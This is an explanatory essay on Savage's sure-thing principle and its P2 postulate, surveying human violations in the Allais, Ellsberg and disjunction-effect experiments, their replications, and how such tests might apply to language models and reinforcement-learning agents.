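# Do human violations of the sure-thing principle carry over to AI agents?

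## The sure-thing principle and what counts as breaking it

According to the sure-thing principle, someone who would prefer an option if they knew an event had happened, and would also prefer it if they knew the event had not happened, should prefer it without knowing either way. Leonard Savage set out the principle in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published in 1954), and it underlies expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics. People break it in several well-known laboratory problems, including one devised by Maurice Allais and another by Daniel Ellsberg. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir described a further violation, the disjunction effect, in which people choose an option when they know how an event turned out, whichever way it went, but decline it when they do not know.

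AI agents might not break the principle, or might break it for different reasons than people do. A language model learns from human writing, which includes both inconsistent choices and textbooks explaining what is wrong with them. Later training rewards good answers, which might remove any inconsistencies the model picked up. An agent that sees only part of its situation can also appear to break the principle without actually breaking it.

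Researchers also differ on which result they want. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) turns three of Shafir and Tversky's tasks into a benchmark. One is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both compete. The model plays it without knowing the other player's move, knowing that the other cooperated, and knowing that the other competed. People cooperate most when they don't know the other's move, and the benchmark rewards a model for reproducing that inconsistency, whereas someone who wanted the model to manage a budget would score the same answers lower.

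So it matters what counts as a break, and this is fussier than the one-sentence version of the principle suggests.

### States, events, acts and outcomes

In Savage's model of a decision, a state is one complete way the world may be, and an event is a set of states. An outcome (Savage's word is "consequence") is anything that may happen to the person, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. In his example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in the bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

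| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

If the cook is also unsure whether one bad egg ruins an omelet, Savage splits the two states into four, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. All uncertainty goes into the states, so an act and a state together determine the outcome.

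Savage introduces the principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. So he buys without knowing who will win. Savage wrote that he knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance", except possibly the assumption that a person's preferences form a consistent ranking.

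He also admitted that the principle seldom settles a decision. In most choices, each act is better in some states and worse in others. In an example from Thoma's *Decision Theory*, living on a boat for a year has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. Neither act is better in both states, so the businessman's reasoning doesn't settle the choice. It can be settled by comparing the acts' expected utilities. An act's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the boat is as likely to be seaworthy as not, living on it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than the 100 for staying at home.

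### P2 and the everyday form

Savage did not make the businessman's reasoning an axiom. It relies on the idea of knowing that an event obtains, and he wanted axioms that mention nothing except preferences between acts. What he adopted was his second postulate, P2, which concerns four acts:

| Act | On E | Off E |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

The acts f and g have the same outcome, Z, if event E does not occur. Z is called their common consequence. The acts f′ and g′ are the same pair with W in place of Z. Under P2, anyone who prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′, and vice versa. Suppose f provides a taxi home if it rains, g provides an umbrella if it rains, and both pay ten dollars if it stays dry. Someone who prefers f must still prefer it if the dry-weather payment for both acts rises to a hundred dollars or drops to nothing.

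P2 lets Savage define a conditional preference without mentioning knowledge. A person prefers f to g given E if they prefer f to g when both acts are modified to have the same outcomes outside E. P2 guarantees that the preference is the same whichever shared outcomes are used.

Liu (2017) shows in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2* that the everyday form of the principle then follows in two steps. Let f be buying the property, g not buying it, and E a Republican win. Suppose the businessman prefers f to g given E and also given not-E.

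1. Start with f and change it to g on E only. The result is a hybrid: do not buy if the Republican wins, buy if the Democrat wins. It differs from f only on E, where the businessman prefers buying, so he prefers f to the hybrid.
2. Now change the hybrid to g off E as well. The result is g itself. The hybrid and g differ only off E, where he again prefers buying, so he prefers the hybrid to g.

He prefers f to the hybrid and the hybrid to g. Preferences are transitive, so he prefers f to g.

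It is odd to have a preference about the hybrid, since nobody can make a purchase today depend on an election next month without writing a special contract. Savage's theory requires such preferences anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that the theory includes many acts that no agent could perform even in principle.

The everyday form does not imply P2, so P2 is the stronger requirement. Liu's counterexample has two prizes, a and b, and can be read as describing a person who hates not knowing which prize is coming. She prefers a for certain to any bet that might pay either prize, and she also prefers b for certain to any such bet. If the common consequence is a when E does not occur, she wants a when E occurs too; if it is b, she wants b. That breaks P2. But she has no settled preference between a and b given E, so the premises of the everyday form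 are never met and she cannot break it.

Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, prove P2 equivalent to a rule of case-by-case reasoning. This seems to conflict with Liu's result, but the two are compatible because the rules have different premises. Baccelli and Hartmann's rule requires f to beat g on each event with only one particular act filling in the other states, while Liu's requires f to beat g with every possible filler. Baccelli and Hartmann's premise is easier to satisfy, so their rule constrains more choices.

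In the Allais and Ellsberg problems, the experimenter tests P2 directly by changing the common consequence and checking whether the preference flips. Experiments on the disjunction effect test the everyday form of the principle, so an agent could pass them and still break P2.

Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies both, and one line of algebra is enough to see it. Write p for the probability of E, and EU(f | E) for the expected utility of f if E holds:

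EU(f) − EU(g) = p × [EU(f | E) − EU(g | E)] + (1 − p) × [EU(f | not E) − EU(g | not E)]

When f and g agree outside E, the second bracket is zero whatever the common consequence is, which gives P2. When neither bracket is negative, the sum isn't negative either, which gives the everyday form. Savage proved the much harder converse, that if a person's preferences satisfy P2 and Savage's other axioms, there is some set of probabilities and utilities under which the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. No such set exists if the preferences violate P2.

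The independence axiom in the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern is a close relative of P2 that covers gambles with stated probabilities. It requires anyone who prefers gamble A to gamble B to also prefer "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for any C. Here C corresponds to the common consequence in P2. These gambles have percentages but no states, so a question that gives only percentages is strictly a test of independence rather than P2. Turning the gambles into acts requires printing the prizes on numbered tickets and drawing one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does for the Allais problem. The reader can then see on which tickets the two options pay the same.

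Even a clear reversal leaves some room for argument about which assumption failed. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, notes that choices between pairs of options do not settle the question. The usual reading of the Allais pattern (taking the certain prize in one problem and the larger, less likely prize in the other) is that people violate independence. The philosopher Isaac Levi kept independence and explained the same choices by dropping the assumption that people can rank any two options.

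### Three conditions on the everyday form

*The Sure Thing* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2021) stresses that the everyday form of the principle is not a truth of logic. Applying it carelessly produces bad advice. It holds only under three conditions.

The acts must not change the probability of the event. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey altered Savage's story to show why, and Pearl (2016) retells his version in *The Sure-Thing Principle*. The election is now for mayor, and the businessman believes that buying the property would help the Democrat, whom he expects to be a disaster for the city. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that under a Republican mayor buying is worth 100 to him and not buying is worth 90, while under a Democrat buying is worth 10 and not buying is worth 0. Buying is better by 10 whoever wins. But if buying raises the Democrat's chances from 20 to 60 percent, its expected utility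 is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46, while that of not buying is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = 72, so he should not buy. In the algebra above, p now has one value under f and another under g.

The statistician Colin Blyth had found the same problem in a guessing game. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hospital's records cover two drugs. Of the patients on drug A, 90 percent had a mild illness; 80 percent of the mild cases and 20 percent of the severe cases recovered. Of the patients on drug B, only 10 percent had a mild illness; 90 percent of the mild cases and 30 percent of the severe cases recovered. A player draws a record at random from one drug's file and bets that the patient recovered. The player should draw from drug B if told that the record will be a mild case, and also if told that it will be a severe one. But a player told nothing should draw from drug A, where 74 percent of all patients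 recovered, against 36 percent on drug B. The choice of file changes the chance of drawing a mild case. In a 2015 conversation with Pearl, Blyth recalled that Savage was worried at first and later denied that the game was a counterexample.

Jeffrey repaired the principle by restricting it to cases where states are independent of acts. Pearl thinks this excludes too many cases. Educated people may be more likely to seek a treatment, which would make education and treatment correlated, but taking the treatment does not make anyone more educated, so the principle still applies. It requires only that the act have no causal influence on the state. Pearl writes this condition as P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)), meaning that the event B is equally likely whether the agent carries out f or g.

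The same act must be available whether or not the agent knows the event. Suppose a person can win 100 dollars by naming the winner of an election, lose 100 by naming the wrong candidate, or receive 20 for passing. Anyone who knows that the Republican won will name the winner, and so will anyone who knows that the Democrat won. Before the result is out, if the candidates are equally likely to win, it is better to pass, because a guess is worth nothing on average. These choices are consistent, because "naming the winner" means saying "the Republican" in one state and "the Democrat" in the other, which a person who does not know the result cannot do. Savage's own analysis of deciding after an observation shows the difference. With two acts, f and g, and one event to observe, a person has four plans: f either way, g either way, f if the event occurs and g if it does not, or the reverse. Without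 the observation, only the first two remain.

Finally, the principle compares one act with another single act, not with whichever act would be best in each state. In the omelet example, the bowl beats the saucer if the egg is good, and throwing the egg away beats the saucer if it is rotten, because neither leaves a saucer to wash. The saucer is therefore not the best act in either state, but it can still be the right choice. Suppose a six-egg omelet is worth 10, a five-egg omelet 8 and no omelet 0, with 1 subtracted for washing a saucer or wasting a good egg. If the egg is good with probability 0.8, the saucer has an expected utility of 8.6, the bowl 8.0 and the bin 7.2. Choosing the saucer is consistent with the principle because no single act beats it in both states. Agents with partial information often make this kind of choice when they accept a small loss to find something out before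 committing themselves.

### What telling someone the event adds

Savage used a preference "given E" as shorthand for a choice between two complete acts whose outcomes can differ only if E holds, made without knowing whether it does. He wanted decisions between acts to reveal preferences, and distrusted introspective questions. Experimenters who study the disjunction effect instead tell people that the event happened, tell them that it did not, or don't tell them either way, and compare the choices.

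That comparison tests the sure-thing principle only if hearing the news does nothing to a person except rule out some states. News can also cheer people up or give them a reason for their choice. Tversky and Shafir's explanation of the effect in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* is that people have one good reason to accept if the event occurred and a different one if it did not, but may have no clear reason without the news. In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa instead directed their subjects' attention to the states in which the choice makes a difference. Choices under this presentation often differed from choices under the standard one, so the way an experimenter elicits a conditional preference can evidently change it. This difference accounts for a large part of several classic anomalies, including the Ellsberg paradox.

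Baccelli and Hartmann distinguish two senses of "knowing" the event, which are learning that it holds while other uncertainty remains and having all uncertainty resolved. Savage's businessman would naturally still face uncertainty, because learning who the next president is would not settle what the property will be worth. A player in a Prisoner's Dilemma who learns the other's move has no uncertainty left, since every payoff is now fixed. Baccelli and Hartmann show that case-by-case reasoning with all uncertainty resolved is equivalent to a separate postulate of Savage's, P3, under which a preference between outcomes stays the same whatever event they occur in. This reasoning does not depend on P2. If players care only about the payoffs, cooperating without knowing the other's move means choosing the act with the lower payoff in every state, which is a cruder mistake than being swayed by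 a common consequence. If they care about other things, such as fairness, cooperating may not be a mistake.

Group averages can also suggest a violation when no individual has broken the principle. Suppose 60 percent of people accept a bet after hearing that they won an earlier one, and 60 percent accept after hearing that they lost. As few as 20 percent may be people who would accept in both cases, and the principle requires only those people to accept without knowing the result. If 30 percent of people who don't know the result accept, it is therefore possible that nobody has broken the principle. Some researchers have instead treated the effect as a violation of the law of total probability, by which an overall probability is a weighted average of the conditional ones. But that law links probabilities within one situation, and people who know the result are in a different situation from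 people who don't. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024) reject the claim that the effect violates the law in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026) also keeps to ordinary probability, by changing how it represents the other player's choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Telling a language model whether the event occurred means adding a sentence to its prompt, and that sentence can change the model's answer for reasons unrelated to the event.

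### Terms for AI agents

A language model is a program that computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. It writes by picking one and repeating the process. Developers first pretrain the model to predict a very large body of text, most of it written by people. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which people or an automatic grader score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model can pick up human habits of choice from the training text and from the graders' preferences.

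The sampling temperature controls how the program picks from the probabilities. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely continuation, and at higher settings it picks less likely ones more often. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs, so "the model prefers f" has to mean something like "the model chooses f in most runs". Suppose a model chooses f in 52 percent of runs when told that the event happened, 52 percent when told that it didn't, and 48 percent when not told either way. By a majority count it has broken the principle, but the difference is too small to support a strong conclusion.

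Helzner addresses this problem with a graded measure of how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility. The measure is zero for random choice and grows without limit as choices approach exact maximisation. It concerns only whether the choices are consistent with one another. An agent can be consistent while disagreeing with every expert, and matching the experts on one question doesn't make it consistent across several. Helzner tried the measure on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long superseded, giving each model a task about insurance claims and one about Ellsberg-style urns while varying the temperature. Temperature had a detectable, orderly effect in two of the four combinations of model and task.

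A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely through reinforcement learning, to reason at length in writing before it answers. This lets it go through the cases one at a time, as the businessman did.

The remaining terms apply to any agent that learns by trial and error, whether it writes text or steers a robot. The agent's policy is the rule, usually learned, that it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action or at the end of a task, and the return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return. Expected return is expected utility with return in place of utility, so a policy that actually maximised it would satisfy P2 by the algebra above.

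However, the acts in that comparison are whole policies. Savage likewise proposed treating a person's choice of a plan as a single decision, so that the cook's options include "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". But he thought it "utterly ridiculous" to expect anyone to plan a whole life this way, or even a picnic or a game of chess. A trained policy does fix in advance how the agent will respond to each thing it may observe. A single move within an episode is not an act in Savage's sense, because its outcome depends on what the agent does afterwards.

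## How people break the principle

### The Allais problems

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais published a challenge to expected utility theory based on two choices between lotteries. *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* gives the amounts in dollars. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Allais expected most people to choose the certain $1 million in the first problem and the chance of $5 million in the second.

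In percentages the two problems don't look closely related. It helps to print the prizes on 100 numbered tickets and draw one:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem: A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First problem: B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second problem: C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second problem: D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

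On tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. This common consequence is $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. The two problems are identical once the last column is covered. P2 therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D as well. The Allais pattern violates P2 because it combines a preference for A over B with a preference for D over C.

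No utility function fits that pair of choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who maximises expected utility and chooses A over B must have

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0), and so 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

If the same person chooses D over C, then

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), and so 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

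The two results contradict each other. The algebra holds whatever the shape of u, so even a strong dislike of risk can't make the pattern consistent. A very cautious person should take A and C.

### How much of the Allais pattern is random error

Much of the later evidence concerns a simpler, related problem, in which the experimenter scales down both chances of winning instead of removing a common consequence. For example, people might choose first between $3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $4,000, and then between a 25 percent chance of $3,000 and a 20 percent chance of $4,000. Dividing both chances by four shrinks both expected utilities in the same proportion (with the utility of nothing set at zero), so the ranking should stay the same. People show the common-ratio effect when they take the sure $3,000 in the first choice but the 20 percent chance of $4,000 in the second.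 Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) report in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that a 2023 survey by Blavatskyy and colleagues found evidence consistent with the effect in 78 percent of 143 studies.

However, people often answer the same question differently when they meet it twice, even a short time apart. Random error of this kind can produce the common-ratio effect in people who have perfectly ordinary expected-utility preferences. Suppose that a random amount is added to the utility of each option just before a person chooses. Write d for the amount by which the expected utility of the sure $3,000 exceeds that of the 80 percent chance of $4,000. Then

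probability of choosing the sure $3,000 = F(d)

probability of choosing the 25 percent chance of $3,000 = F(0.25 × d)

where F is a rising curve that equals one half at zero. The errors are the same size in both problems, but the real difference between the options is four times smaller in the scaled-down one, so error swamps it more easily. With a common choice of curve (the logistic) and d = 1, people take the sure $3,000 in 73 percent of choices and the 25 percent chance of $3,000 in 56 percent. If the errors are independent, 32 percent of people will show the common-ratio effect and only 15 percent will show its mirror image. An experimenter who compared those figures would report a violation of expected utility that nobody had committed. If d were −1, the imbalance would run the other way, so the result depends partly on which prizes the experimenter happened to pick.

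This error model doesn't threaten Allais's original pair. There the difference in expected utility is 0.11 u(1) − 0.10 u(5) − 0.01 u(0) in both problems, so errors of equal size should affect both choices equally. (Errors might not be of equal size, of course. Option B has three possible prizes and A has one.)

McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) tried to get around the problem by asking for valuations instead of choices. In the example, a person names the certain sum that is as good as an 80 percent chance of $4,000, and then the sum for which a 25 percent chance is as good as a 20 percent chance of $4,000. Under expected utility the two sums should be equal. A person who especially likes certainty should name a smaller sum in the first question. Individuals differed a great deal, but McGranaghan and colleagues found little support for a systematic effect across the group. People whose valuations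 showed the effect also tended to show it in paired choices, which suggests that the method measured something relevant.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid object to the model of error behind this work. If independent random amounts are added to the utilities of whole lotteries, a person's preferences at any given moment almost never fit expected utility, and the person may even choose a plainly worse lottery. An alternative is to let the utility of money vary from moment to moment but apply it consistently to every lottery at each moment. A person would then prefer the sure $3,000 exactly when they would also prefer the 25 percent chance of it. The two rates should therefore match, and a gap between them is evidence against expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also prove that with additive errors almost any pair of average valuations is compatible with expected utility, which makes the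 averages a poor test.

In their own test, they count a person as preferring an option if the person chooses it more than half the time, and they look for preferences that flip. The imaginary people above show no flip, since 73 and 56 percent are both over half. By this test, 41 percent of the 143 studies show the common-ratio effect and 7 percent show the reverse. The 41 percent is far below 78 percent, but the effect is still much more common than its reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, the effect and its reverse each appear 10 percent of the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the low figure to the choice of prizes and probabilities, since earlier experimenters mostly used a narrow range. Outside that range, the effect weakens even in simulated agents that follow prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Tversky's descriptive account of choice, in which people value gains and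 losses from a reference point and distort probabilities.

The majority test can still mislead when preferences differ within a group, because the majority can flip even if everyone is an expected-utility maximiser who makes mistakes. Suppose that 70 percent of a group have d = 1 and the other 30 percent have d = −4, with the same logistic errors as before. The sure $3,000 then gets 52 percent of choices, and the 25 percent chance of $3,000 gets 47 percent. This flip is small, and such mixtures are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 41 and 7 percent, but repeated choices by the same person would be better evidence than group majorities.

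### Ellsberg's urn

In the Allais problems every probability is given. Daniel Ellsberg's problem, published in 1961, leaves some of them out. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and each bet pays $100 on the colours shown:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0–60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
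| First problem: red | $100 | nothing | nothing |
| First problem: black | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| Second problem: red or yellow | $100 | nothing | $100 |
| Second problem: black or yellow | nothing | $100 | $100 |

People usually bet on red in the first problem and on black or yellow in the second. The common consequence is now the payoff for a yellow ball, which is nothing on either bet in the first problem and $100 on either bet in the second. P2 therefore requires anyone who bets on red in the first problem to bet on red or yellow in the second.

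With only two outcomes, the person should simply take the bet with the higher probability of winning. Choosing red over black requires P(red) > P(black). Choosing black or yellow over red or yellow requires

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

and so P(black) > P(red). No assignment of probabilities satisfies both, including assignments that ignore the stated number of red balls.

In both problems people choose the bet with a known chance of winning, which is one third for red and two thirds for black or yellow. This preference is called ambiguity aversion. One possible explanation is that people judge each bet by the composition of the urn that would be worst for it. The bet on black can't win if there are no black balls, and the bet on red or yellow wins only a third of the time if there are no yellow balls. Several theories of choice build on this cautious rule, and some of their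 defenders consider it rational.

Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, tested whether people avoid ambiguity only out of caution of this sort. They used two urns of 100 balls. One held 50 red and 50 blue balls, and the other held red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. A participant won $3 if two balls drawn from the same urn, with the first put back before the second draw, had the same colour. If a fraction p of the balls is red, the chance of a match is

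p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)²

which is never below one half. The 50–50 urn is the worst possible urn for this bet. At one third red, for instance, the chance of winning is 5/9. A person who assumes the worst about the unknown urn should be indifferent between the urns, and anyone else should prefer the unknown one.

Of 708 people in a sample chosen to represent the US population, 55 percent valued the bet on the 50–50 urn more highly than the bet on the unknown urn. Each participant stated the sure sum worth as much as each bet, in steps of ten cents, and did this twice for most bets so that Jabarian and Lazarus could correct for measurement error. They had already dropped 172 of 880 people for failing attention checks or for giving two very different values to the same bet. The 55 percent figure is hard to interpret on its own, because careless answers would also lead many people to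 value the wrong bet more highly. One treatment makes carelessness a less likely explanation. When both urns were ambiguous, participants correctly preferred the one whose contents were more lopsided, so they had grasped that lopsided contents make the bet better. They still went on to prefer the 50–50 urn to the unknown one as strongly as people who hadn't first compared two ambiguous urns.

This breaks the sure-thing principle more directly than Ellsberg's own problem does. The events are the possible compositions of the unknown urn. Drawing from that urn gives a better chance of the same $3 for every composition except 50–50, where the two urns are equally good. Someone who would choose the better chance on learning the composition would therefore never prefer the known urn. The cautious rule can't explain the preference for the known urn either, which is why Jabarian and Lazarus conclude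 that people dislike ambiguity itself.

People who avoid ambiguous bets may dislike something broader than ambiguity. Jabarian and Lazarus cite experiments by Halevy in 2007, in which people who avoided ambiguous urns also tended to avoid compound lotteries, where one draw with known chances decides which lottery a person plays next. A later replication that corrected for measurement error found that the correlation between the two might be close to 1. All the probabilities in a compound lottery are known, but people may not do the calculation needed to combine them. This fits Esponda and Vespa's finding that part of the Ellsberg paradox depends on how the experimenter directs people's attention to the states.

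A single pair of choices also can't show how badly expected utility fits a person's behaviour in general. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) measured this with a revealed-preference test, which calculates how close a person's set of choices comes to one that some utility function (and, where probabilities are unknown, some set of probabilities) could have generated. They ran the test on choices with unknown probabilities and an analogous one on choices with known probabilities. People came as close to maximising expected utility in one setting as in the other. This doesn't mean that people satisfied Savage's axioms, because the result only compares the two settings. But if ambiguity were the main reason people depart from expected utility, their choices should have fitted it noticeably less well when the probabilities were unknown. Dembo and colleagues did find more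 room for rival theories in that setting, and large differences between individuals.

### The disjunction effect

Tversky and Shafir asked 98 students to imagine that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and offered them the same gamble again. Over about two and a half weeks, each student answered three versions, in which they had won the first gamble, had lost it, or did not yet know the result. Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos report in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* that 69 percent accepted after a win, 59 percent after a loss and 36 percent when the result was unknown. The rates were almost the same, at 69, 57 and 38 percent, in separate groups of 71 students who each saw only one version.

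In a second problem, students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam, felt run-down, and could buy a cheap five-day Christmas trip to Hawaii. The offer would expire the next day. They could buy the trip, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the price for one more day. *A Quantum-Conceptual Explanation of Violations of Expected Utility in Economics* (Aerts, Broekaert and colleagues, 2010) reports that 54 percent bought the trip when they knew they had passed and 57 percent when they knew they had failed. When they would not learn their grade until the day after the offer expired, only 32 percent bought the trip and 61 percent paid the $5.

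Tversky and Shafir's explanation for both problems is that people may lack a clear reason to act until they know the result. In a passage quoted in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014), they describe the trip as a reward for a student who has passed, and as a consolation and a rest before the resit for one who has failed. In the gamble, as *New Empirical Evidence on Disjunction Effect and Cultural Dependence* (2017) retells it, a winner has spare money to play with and a loser has a chance to recover the loss. Tversky and Shafir add in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* that people are often reluctant to think each case through.

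They also offered a version of this account based on prospect theory. To illustrate, suppose a gain of x dollars has the value x^0.65 and a loss of x dollars has the value −x^0.75.

- After a win, stopping leaves the person $200 up, which is worth 31.3. Playing again leaves them $400 or $100 up, worth 34.5 on average, so they play.
- After a loss, stopping leaves them $100 down, worth −31.6. Playing again leaves them $100 up or $200 down, worth −16.6 on average, so again they play.
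- If they don't know the result and consider the new gamble by itself, it offers a gain of $200 or a loss of $100. The average value is −0.2, slightly worse than the zero they get from refusing, so they stop.

If people had averaged over the two cases, playing would have been worth 9.0 and stopping −0.2. On this account, their mistake is to leave the earlier gamble out of the calculation because they don't know its result.

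Shafir and Tversky found a related pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma, reported in *Thinking through uncertainty*. Participants played a series of one-shot games, each supposedly against a different student, and saw each game in three versions. Based on the rates of competing given in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, players cooperated 3 percent of the time when they knew the other had competed, 16 percent when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37 percent when they didn't know. *Thinking through uncertainty* calls this nonconsequential reasoning, meaning that people don't properly consider each branch of the decision. Shafir and Tversky also suggested that some players act as if their own cooperation could help bring about the other's. The sure-thing principle wouldn't apply to a player who truly believed that, because it requires that the act have no influence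 on the event.

### What the group rates can establish

Because group averages can look inconsistent when no individual is, these percentages don't show directly how many people broke the principle. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens work out what can be inferred from rates alone. With acceptance rates of 69 and 59 percent in the two known cases, at least 28 percent of people (69 + 59 − 100) must accept in both, and the principle requires those people to accept when the result is unknown. Applying the same reasoning to people who decline in both cases gives an upper limit, and together the two form what Gelastopoulos and Le Mens call the disjunction law:

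x(E) + x(not E) − 1 ≤ x(unknown) ≤ x(E) + x(not E)

Here each x is the share of people who take the action in that condition. Rates outside these limits prove that somebody broke the principle. Rates inside them are always compatible with nobody having done so. The lower limit can be checked for each of the original experiments:

| Experiment | Action | E | Not E | Unknown | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
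| Gamble, same students | accept | 69% | 59% | 36% | 28% |
| Gamble, separate groups | accept | 69% | 57% | 38% | 26% |
| Hawaii | buy | 54% | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | compete | 97% | 84% | 63% | 81% |

Only the Prisoner's Dilemma falls below its limit. In at least 18 percent of the sets of three answers, the player must have competed both when told the other player had competed and when told they had cooperated, but cooperated when the other player's move was unknown.

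The Hawaii result doesn't show that people violate the principle, although Aerts and colleagues take it as a clear demonstration. If wanting the trip after a pass were unrelated to wanting it after a fail, 31 percent of students would want it in both cases, which is close to the 32 percent who bought it without knowing their grade. For students who would go in only one case, it makes sense to pay the $5 fee and decide once the grade arrives.

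The evidence for the gamble is better because the same 98 students answered all three versions. Forty accepted after a win and also after a loss, but 26 of those forty declined when they didn't know the result. Another four declined in both known cases but accepted in the unknown one. In total, 30 of the 98 students gave answers that break the principle.

Broekaert and colleagues object to counting people in this way, since each answer is partly random and a set of three answers may not reflect any settled preference. Their reproduction of the original data supports this objection. If every student's three answers were independent draws at the group's rates, the share who accepted twice and then declined would be 0.69 × 0.59 × 0.64, or 26 percent. The actual share was 27 percent, and the other seven combinations of answers also match the independent figures to within about one percentage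 point. A student's answer to one version is therefore practically no help in predicting the same student's answer to another, and the count of 30 students doesn't establish a stable group of violators. The students could still have shown the disjunction effect, because if they all shared the same tendencies, each would usually accept when the result was known and usually decline when it wasn't. The most important question is whether the drop in the unknown condition appears again when other people run the experiment.

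### Repeating the experiments

Often it doesn't. Kühberger, Komunska and Perner repeated the gamble in 2001 with the original stakes converted to Austrian schillings, with lower stakes, with the same people answering every version, and with real money. As Broekaert and colleagues recount, none of these experiments found a significant effect. Lambdin and Burdsal argued in 2007 that the relevant people are those who accept in both known cases, and that on this measure the effect may survive. The share of those people who then decline in the unknown case has varied widely:

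| Study | Participants | Accept in both known cases | Of these, decline when unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir | 98 | 41% | 65% |
| Kühberger, Komunska and Perner | 35 | 37% | 23% |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 55 | 38% | 43% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known cases first | 407 | 45% | 18% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown case first | 415 | 39% | 17% |

The last two rows come from an online study of 1,119 people and cover one of the several stakes it used. Broekaert and colleagues found no evidence in the study that people violated the sure-thing principle. They did find that group rates shifted among the more risk-averse participants, in a direction that depended on the order of the questions. These participants gambled less often in the unknown case when the known cases came first, and more often when the unknown case came first. Less risk-averse participants showed neither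 shift.

The order effect is hard to reconcile with Tversky and Shafir's explanation. They reported in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* that people satisfy the principle once they are aware of what they would prefer given each outcome. People who have just answered both known cases should be the most aware of those preferences, yet this was the order in which the disjunction effect appeared. Broekaert and colleagues also found that the prospect-theory account could not properly explain their data.

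In *Replication*, Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021) closely replicated both problems with 890 online participants. For the Hawaii problem, the association between the information people had and the choice they made was somewhat stronger than in the original, with a Cramér's V of 0.30 against 0.22 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. For the gamble, it fell from 0.26 to 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero. The results were much the same when each participant answered all the versions. The Hawaii result therefore replicated and the gamble result did not, and the Hawaii result is the one that a sensible wish to wait for information could explain.

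Some experiments also cast doubt on whether uncertainty drives the Hawaii result. Aerts and colleagues discuss variations in which the effect depended on an irrelevant goal that the wording introduced, not on whether the student knew the grade. They treat this as evidence that the whole setting of a question influences the choice. It might equally be evidence that people answer the question they think the experimenter is asking.

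### Total probability and quantum-style models

Researchers who see a violation of the law of total probability in the disjunction effect write the overall chance of accepting the gamble as

P(accept) = P(win) × P(accept | win) + P(loss) × P(accept | loss)

so it must lie between the two conditional chances. The observed 36 percent does not lie between 59 and 69 percent, and a literature has grown up around models of thought in which the law fails.

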